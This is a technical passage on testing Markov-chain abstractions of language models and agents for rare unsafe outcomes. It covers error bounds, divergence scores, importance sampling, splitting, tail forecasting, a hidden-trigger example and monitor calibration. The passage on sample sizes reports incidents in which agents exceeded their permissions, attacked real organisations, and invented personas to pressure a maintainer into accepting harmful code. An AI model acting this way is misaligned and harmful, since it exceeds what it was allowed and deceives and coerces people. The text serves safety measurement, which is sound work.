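The CTL guarantee has to account for how small errors accumulate over a run. Let η be the largest total error in the outgoing probabilities of any state. Let C be the smallest probability, over all states where the outcome is still undecided, that it will be decided within ℓ steps. The error in the probability of reaching a given set of states is then at most ℓη/C.

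Suppose a system stays in one state with probability 0.9998 at each step, and moves to a safe or an unsafe end state with probability 0.0001 each. It ends unsafely half the time. If the learned table instead has probabilities of 0.00015 for the safe end state and 0.00005 for the unsafe one, the learned chain ends unsafely a quarter of the time. η is 0.0001 and C is 0.0002 for one step, so the bound is 0.5. The actual error in the probability of ending unsafely is 0.25, even though no entry in the table is wrong by more than 0.00005.

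The broader guarantee also assumes that the source is a Markov chain on the same states, which is usually false when the chain abstracts a neural network. In the trigger example, the network reaches U without passing through N with probability 0.005, while the chain does so with probability 0.00005. CTL can express this property. If the source were Markov, the gap would shrink towards zero as data accumulated, but here it stays the same with any amount of data because M has no single set of transition probabilities to estimate.

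Rare states would be a problem even for a true Markov source, since the broader guarantee requires enough visits to every state. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) show that the number of observations needed to learn a chain from one long sequence necessarily depends on the long-run probability of the chain's rarest state. It also depends on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

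### Scores that limit relative error

A score that limits relative error has to penalise large ratios between the two models' probabilities. The strictest is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, the logarithm of the largest ratio on any trace:

D∞(P‖Q) = ln max P(x)/Q(x), over all traces x

If no trace is more than r times as probable under the network as under the chain, then the same is true of every event, because an event's probability is the sum of its traces' probabilities. An analyst who knew r could multiply the chain's estimate for any failure, however rare, by r to get an upper limit on that failure's probability under the network.

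The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1, lies between this and the KL divergence in strictness. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it limits the difference on any event A to √(χ² Q(A)(1 − Q(A))), which shrinks as the event becomes rarer. The following table uses each score's value in the trigger example to limit the true rate of a failure that the chain puts at one in a million:

| Score | Value in the trigger example | Highest true rate |
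|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.0099 | 0.99% |
| KL divergence | 0.0245 | 0.34% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.50 | 0.071% |
| Rényi divergence of infinite order | 4.6 (a ratio of 100) | 0.01% |

The last score guards only against underestimation. From the chain to the network, it is infinite, just as the KL divergence is.

Samples alone can't establish the stricter scores. Suppose two networks are identical except that one produces a certain unsafe trace with probability 10⁻⁸ and the other never does. There is a 99% chance that the trace doesn't appear in a million runs of the first network, in which case the data look the same for both. If the chain gives the trace a probability of 10⁻¹², the ratio of the network's probability to the chain's is 10,000 for the first network and zero for the second, but the average score, KL divergence, differs by less than 10⁻⁷ nats.

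An analyst can certify a maximum ratio only by making an assumption about behaviour that is absent from the data. One such assumption is that every possible trace has at least a known minimum probability, because enough runs would then reveal all of them. Language models don't satisfy this assumption in any useful form, since softmax gives every token a positive probability and the product of these probabilities over a long text can be extremely small.

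Another approach is to limit the ratio at each step and multiply the limits. A language model outputs its full next-token distribution, so an analyst can calculate these ratios exactly after any given prefix. But the limit would have to hold after every possible prefix, including untested ones. Even small ratios also compound quickly, and 1.01 per step becomes about 145 over 500 steps.

Relative error can still be useful for comparing methods on benchmark cases where the true probabilities are known. Squared error is unsuitable because it nearly ignores rare events. Estimating a 1% event at 1.1% costs a million times as much as giving a one-in-a-million event probability zero. The Itakura-Saito loss uses the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

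loss = r − ln r − 1

The loss is 94.4 for an estimate 100 times too low, like the chain's failure rate after T, and 3.6 for one 100 times too high. This asymmetry suits applications in which a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, but the loss is infinite for any estimate of zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalise underestimation than overestimation. In its experiments on small transformers, with target probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, the choice of loss changed which estimation method scored best. A method that tended to overestimate could score best when underestimation was penalised heavily, while a less biased method often did better under roughly symmetric penalties. A report on an abstraction's rare-event estimates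 should therefore state which kind of error its score penalises more.

### Evidence that learned models misjudge rare text

The limits above describe the worst case. It is harder to test whether trained models make such errors in practice, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using a neural network to define an artificial language in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence. The network was a GPT-2-medium model they had trained on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They then trained LSTMs and other GPT-2 models on a million sentences from this language and scored them on 500,000 new ones.

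The trained models gave most of the new sentences too low a probability. Some of this is unavoidable. Over sentences drawn from the true distribution, the average log-ratio of the model's probability to the true one is minus the KL divergence, so any imperfect model underestimates on average by this measure. The underestimation was worse for rarer sentences, which is the more informative finding.

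Length partly explains why the models underestimate the probability of rare sentences, because longer sentences are usually rarer and have more tokens on which errors can accumulate. But the errors on long sentences were larger than LeBrun and colleagues expected from multiplying the average error per token by the length. Increasing the training set from one million to 30 million sentences lowered the perplexity of GPT-2-medium from 25.4 to 21.6 and reduced the underestimation, but the underestimation levelled off before reaching zero.

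LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, and found that the missing probability had gone to nonsense: the model overestimated the probability of heavily damaged sentences. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) offers a possible explanation. It describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which protects the model from an enormous loss when an unexpected word appears. The paper assumes this mixture rather than measuring it, but the assumption predicts the same kind of error.

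These results don't transfer directly to Markov abstractions, because the models in the experiment were neural networks and the true language was the output of a small transformer. A rare kind of failure also differs from a rare sentence because it may include a huge number of sentences. A chain can badly underestimate the probability of one trace, such as S, T, M, U, and still get the total probability of U right. However, a similar bias is plausible because researchers fit hidden Markov models to language models in much the same way, by maximising the likelihood of samples.

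A correlation between the two models' probabilities would not reveal this bias. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained language models on sentences generated from a grammar of 2.5 million rules, which also provides exact probabilities. They measured the match by rank correlation and by R², the share of the variation in the grammar's log-probabilities that the model's can predict. If a model's log-probabilities were 1.05 times the true ones plus a constant, both scores would be perfect. But the model would understate the probability of a sentence with a true log-probability of −100 by a factor of 55, relative to a sentence at −20.

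More recently, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) suggests that making models larger doesn't automatically correct errors of this kind. The paper compares how unpredictable models' own text is with how well the same models predict human text. Base models of up to about 70 billion parameters generated text that was too unpredictable, and the gap grew as the text became longer. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the error fell so slowly with scale that reducing it tenfold would take roughly ten billion times as much data. On code, it fell moderately faster.

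Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally produces a token that was rare in its training data, which then derails the text that follows. They didn't repeat LeBrun and colleagues' experiment, but their explanation also involves too much probability on unlikely continuations. Their explanation implies that an abstraction built by running a model on human-written text may lack states that the model enters in its own long generations.

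The error can also go the other way. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced unpredictability and the largest tuned models produced text that was too predictable. Truncation during sampling has a similar effect. Hewitt and colleagues note that GPT-2-large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so a common setting that keeps only the most likely words until their probabilities total 95% removes every alternative. Without smoothing, an abstraction fitted to runs with this setting would give zero probability to continuations that the untruncated model chooses 4% of the time. An analyst therefore can't correct an abstraction's rare-event estimates by a standard factor. The abstraction should be built with the same tuned model and sampling settings that users will encounter.

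## Testing an abstraction on the rare event itself

Average scores are consistent with a wide range of failure rates, so an analyst who needs the rate of one failure should test the chain on that failure. The analyst defines the unsafe event, computes its probability on the chain with a model checker, and measures how often it happens in fresh runs of the network. The analyst then compares the two numbers, allowing for sampling error.

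### Defining the event and the tolerance

The definition of a failure should refer only to the network's outputs or actions. If "unsafe" instead means that the hidden state falls in a certain cluster, the abstraction map determines which runs count as failures, and the chain can pass the test even when half of the harmful replies fall in other clusters. The analyst also has to fix the source of inputs, the sampling settings and the maximum run length, because the failure rate depends on all of them.

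For text, the count usually comes from a judge, a second model that labels each output. Its false alarms matter more as the failure gets rarer. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches all of these but also flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, the estimated rate is about eleven times the true rate. People should therefore check the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest.

It is also best to choose a tolerance before looking at the results. Suppose 1,000 fresh runs of the trigger example contain five unsafe endings. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.21% to 1.17%, which includes the predictions of both a chain that predicts 0.3% and one that predicts 1%. A stricter rule would pass a chain only if the whole interval lies within a factor of two of its prediction. The fitted chain predicts 0.5%, so the interval would have to lie between 0.25% and 1%, which would take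 more than 1,000 runs to show.

The chain's prediction also has sampling error. The analyst can estimate it with the bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing whole traces from the fitting data with replacement, refitting the chain, and recomputing the prediction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies the bootstrap to chains fitted to agents. It also computes Bayesian intervals for each transition probability, which typically agree with the bootstrap intervals to within about 0.01.

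### Agreement that comes for free

As the previous section showed, a chain fitted by raw counts to complete runs always has the same failure rate as those runs. It also has the same average run length, because it matches the average number of visits to each state.

Smoothing breaks the equality. If the analyst adds one to every count in the trigger example, including those for impossible transitions, the chain's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.54%. The difference comes entirely from the smoothing, so it isn't evidence about the network. Runs cut short by a time limit also break the equality. The chain then predicts how the unfinished runs would have ended, which is impossible by counting alone, but the prediction is only as good as the Markov assumption.

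Comparing the chain's overall failure rate with the rate in fresh runs doesn't test the chain's structure. The chain's rate is the failure frequency in the first sample, so this only compares the frequencies in two samples. A difference can indicate that the inputs have changed or that the first sample was too small.

Time limits make the test harder to pass. Suppose a network always spends exactly ten steps in one state and then fails. Each run has ten visits to that state and one exit, so the chain leaves it with probability 0.1 at each step. The network and the chain both eventually fail in every run, after ten steps on average. But the chain predicts failure within five steps in 41% of runs, and the network never fails that early.

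In the trigger example, every run takes three steps, so a time limit reveals nothing. The analyst can instead test from a prefix by putting the network in the situation after T, running it repeatedly, and comparing its failure rate with the chain's 0.5%. Ten runs are usually enough, because the network will fail in about five of them, while the probability of two or more failures under the chain is only about one in 1,000. An analyst who tests many prefixes needs a stricter threshold for each, since 20 separate tests at the 5% level would raise one false alarm on average.

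### Checks on chains learned from agent traces

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits a chain to half of the traces from each of seven simulated agent systems. For every number of steps d, it then compares the chain's probability of success within d steps with the observed frequency in the held-out half. The largest gap for any system was 0.053, and the median was 0.048. A statistical test of the time to success did not reject any of the seven chains.

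This is a better test than comparing overall rates, but an allowed gap of five percentage points is too large for rare failures. A chain could assign zero probability to a failure that occurs 4% of the time and still pass. The traces also came from controlled simulations, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves raw trajectories from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two widely used agent benchmarks, to future work.

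*ProbGuard* uses its chain in a runtime monitor and reports the effects of acting on the predictions. In driving simulations, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. A stricter setting that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but lowered task completion further.

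These results are directly relevant to someone who wants a working monitor, but they don't establish that a predicted risk of 10% means one failure in ten. A monitor only has to give dangerous states a higher risk than safe ones, because the user can adjust the threshold. The individual probabilities can also be quite uncertain. In *ProbGuard*'s illustration of a household agent, the stove goes from off to on in 31 of 184 transitions, or 16.85%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 23%.

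Calibration is a common test of predicted probabilities. The analyst groups all the moments at which the monitor predicted about the same risk, then checks how often a failure followed. The fitted chain in the trigger example passes this test perfectly. It predicts a risk of 0.5% at S, N, T and M, which makes 30,000 predictions in 10,000 runs, and an unsafe ending follows exactly 0.5% of them (150). But the predicted risk doesn't change when T appears, so a monitor based on this chain would never warn anyone about the trigger. To detect this problem, the analyst has to check calibration separately for each state or prefix.

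### How many runs a rare event needs

To estimate a failure rate p to within a relative error r at 95% confidence, an analyst needs about

n = 1.96² (1 − p) / (r² p)

independent runs. For r = 10%, this means observing about 384 failures, however rare they are. A rough estimate needs far fewer: with eight observed failures, the interval extends about a factor of two in each direction. Ruling out a rate of p or more takes about 3/p runs without a failure, by the rule of three.

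| True failure rate | Clean runs to rule it out | Runs for a factor of two | Runs for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 1,600 | 76,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 million | 384 million |

Tests of agents are often much smaller than this. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented several online personas to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

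Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. Even 122 clean runs would only have shown that the rate was below about 2.4%. The rate also varied widely between models. The published counts imply that nine of the ten affected runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, for an interval of 11% to 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run in 35 (0.5% to 14.5%). The other five models had none in 44, which leaves rates of up to 6.6% possible.

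Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub with instructions for others, and later agents found and used them, so one failure made others more likely. The rate also comes from an unusual set-up. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

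Much larger samples exist. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about 2 in 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6. But the incidents happened because a misconfiguration connected a supposedly sealed environment to the internet. The rate among runs with that fault could be far higher, just as the failure rate after T is far higher than the overall rate.

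### Forcing the trigger

If the analyst suspects that certain prompts are dangerous and knows how common they are, the simplest way to save runs is stratified sampling. The analyst divides the prompts into groups, tests each group separately, and weights the results:

p = Σ w_g p_g

where w_g is the share of group g in normal use and p_g is its failure rate. In the trigger example, 500 runs with the trigger would produce about 250 failures, and 500 without it would produce none. The estimate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005.

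The upper limit is much looser than this estimate suggests. Five hundred clean runs on ordinary prompts only show that the failure rate on those prompts is below 0.6%. Since ordinary prompts make up 99% of use, the overall rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. To lower that limit, the analyst would have to run more ordinary prompts, even though every observed failure came from the other group.

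Importance sampling reaches the same goal by changing the probabilities within each run. The analyst draws runs from a distribution G in which failures are more common, then weights each run x to correct for the change:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [P(x) / G(x)] × (1 if x is unsafe, otherwise 0)

where P is the network's own distribution. Suppose the analyst forces the trigger in half of the runs and changes nothing else. A run through T then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and a run through N has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. In 1,000 runs, about 500 pass through T and 250 of those end at U, so the estimate is 250 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.005.

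The estimate has a standard error of 0.00027. With 1,000 ordinary runs, the standard error would be 0.0022, and matching the precision of the forced runs would take about 66,000. Forcing the trigger every time would lower the standard error further, to 0.00016, but G would then give zero probability to every run through N. If the network also failed once in 1,000 ordinary runs, the true rate would be about 0.006, but the estimate would stay at 0.005 however many runs the analyst added, and its standard error would not reflect the missing failures.

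The fitted chain assigns a risk to every state, but those risks would not help in choosing G in this example, because the chain predicts the same risk after N and T. A sampler that favoured states with high predicted risk would still include the trigger in only 1% of runs. Importance sampling requires information about dangerous inputs from another source, such as earlier incidents, people who try to break the model, or the network's own gradients.

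### Importance sampling in real networks

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) provides the standard benchmark for these methods. The task is to estimate how often a small transformer's top choice for the next token is a given target token when the input is random. The inputs come from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently. For each pair of distribution and model, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured those probabilities with 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls.

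Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The first uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's score and samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only together.

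The other two methods do not search for inputs that trigger the target. One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each final hidden vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning n real vectors into n² artificial ones. It then counts how many would produce the target.

Both importance samplers beat the recombination method, which beat the normal curve. The normal curve was barely better than guessing the same value for every target. The position-by-position sampler did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to more complex interactions between tokens in the larger models.

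The ranking has some caveats. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the reference values for the rarest targets are noisy. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero and their loss function can't handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have the true values for this adjustment in practice. In their own comparison, the importance samplers often estimated zero for the rarest targets, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

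Importance sampling also has a limit in principle. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, so an importance sampler would return zero, although the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A deliberately hidden trigger could pose a similar problem. They also acknowledge that their benchmark is far from real safety failures, because it covers a single token with no randomness in the output.

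In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole replies. They fixed the prompt and estimated how often random sampling from a model would produce a harmful reply. To find harmful replies more often, they sampled from a less safe version of the same model, kept close to the original, and weighted each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions.

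They first showed that many prompts can produce such failures, though each prompt rarely does. On a test set of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% when it always chose its most probable token. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An abstraction built from one run per prompt would contain hardly any of these failures.

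Importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, the direct estimates used only 10,000 samples. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, that would give about ten failures and an interval of 0.05% to 0.18%, so the comparison can't show which estimate was closer to the truth for the rarest failures.

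The rates were also sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, the probability of a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 with the riskiest rewording. An abstraction validated on one phrasing of a request may therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude on another. The rewordings are natural groups for the worst-group test.

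For conversations, Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the weights of the model's replies and uses a simulated user to supply the other turns. They did not test this formula, and their experiments cover only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Long agent runs are likely to be harder, because as the ratios multiply, a few runs can end up with most of the total weight and largely determine the estimate.

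### Splitting a rare event into stages

Importance splitting, also called multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of failure without changing the network's own probabilities. It defines a series of stages on the way to failure and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. When a run reaches a new stage, the program saves it and continues it several times with fresh random choices. The program drops runs that fall behind.

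The saving can be large. If half of the runs pass each stage, the probability of passing 20 stages is about one in a million. With 1,000 runs at each stage and independent continuations, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 14%. Direct sampling would need about 50 million runs for the same precision.

To define the stages, the analyst needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. A good chain's predicted risk can serve as this score even if its probabilities are somewhat wrong. The predicted risk fails again in the trigger example because it stays at 0.5% until the run ends. Using T as a stage works, because about ten of 1,000 runs reach it and about half of their continuations fail. But an estimate based on ten visits to T has a relative error of about 32%, no matter how many times the program continues those runs.

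Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Their program works on the network's final hidden vectors rather than on text, because small changes to text often have abrupt effects. The score is the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor. At each stage, the program discards the vectors with the lowest scores, copies the others, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current level.

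This avoided most of the zero estimates, and the results were less biased than those of the recombination method. But the program draws its vectors from a distribution fitted to ordinary hidden states, and some of these vectors may not correspond to any real input. For one input distribution, random hexadecimal strings, Parulekar and Liu traced severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. Markov abstractions have the same weakness, since they also replace the network's actual states with a simplified distribution that may be least accurate for rare behaviour.

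### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

When even these methods can't reach a failure, the analyst can extrapolate from milder cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates for each prompt the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, then forecasts the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the score against the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find one with a score that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often lie close to a straight line. The method then fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to make the forecast.

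Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each have a probability p of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing the rare event, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Between these thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this trend continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

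Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the curve-fitting method.

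In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific sentence, because its probability is quick to compute. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply instead. They forecast the worst case among 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%, with good results. But a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, which makes the forecast easier than one for new requests.

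Extrapolation works only if risk increases smoothly from one prompt to the next. A trigger that raises the probability of failure from almost nothing to one half would not follow the extrapolated trend, and a sample without the trigger would contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

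### A score report for the trigger example

To judge an abstraction, a reader needs to know the data, the scoring mode and the baselines as well as the scores. For the trigger example, we estimate the chain without smoothing from 10,000 runs, 1% of which contain the trigger, and score it on 10,000 fresh runs from the same source. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume their counts match the true probabilities exactly. Every score in the first table is network-fed, and the one-step distance and KL divergence use the network's exact probabilities at each step. The baselines are a single-state model and a rule that always predicts a safe ending.

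| Score | Result | 95% interval | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 99.5% | 99.3% to 99.6% | 99.5% (always safe) |
| Recall on U | 0% | below 5.8% | 0% (always safe) |
| Average one-step TV | 0.0033 | 0.0030 to 0.0036 | 0.67 (one state) |
| KL divergence per trace, in nats | 0.0245 | 0.021 to 0.028 | 3.32 (one state) |
| Runs with an unseen transition | 0% | below 0.03% | 0% (one state) |

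The second table compares failure rates. The chain's predictions are stand-alone. The rate after T comes from another 500 runs with the trigger forced, and the other rates come from the 10,000 fresh runs.

| Event | Chain | Network | 95% interval for the network | Within a factor of two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe ending, all runs | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.38% to 0.66% | yes |
| Unsafe ending after N | 0.5% | 0% | below 0.03% | no |
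| Unsafe ending after T | 0.5% | 50% | 46% to 54% | no |

Runs with the trigger score worst on every measure that varies between groups. Their label agreement is 50%, and the chain underestimates their failure rate by a factor of 100.

The evidence shows only that, for inputs from the same source and with the trigger in about 1% of runs, the chain estimates the overall failure rate to within a factor of two. A simple count of failures would have done the same. Analysts should not use the chain to identify dangerous prompts, monitor runs in progress, or predict the failure rate where the trigger is more common. An analyst who splits M according to history in response to these results should test the new chain on a fresh set of runs, because the current set has already influenced its design.
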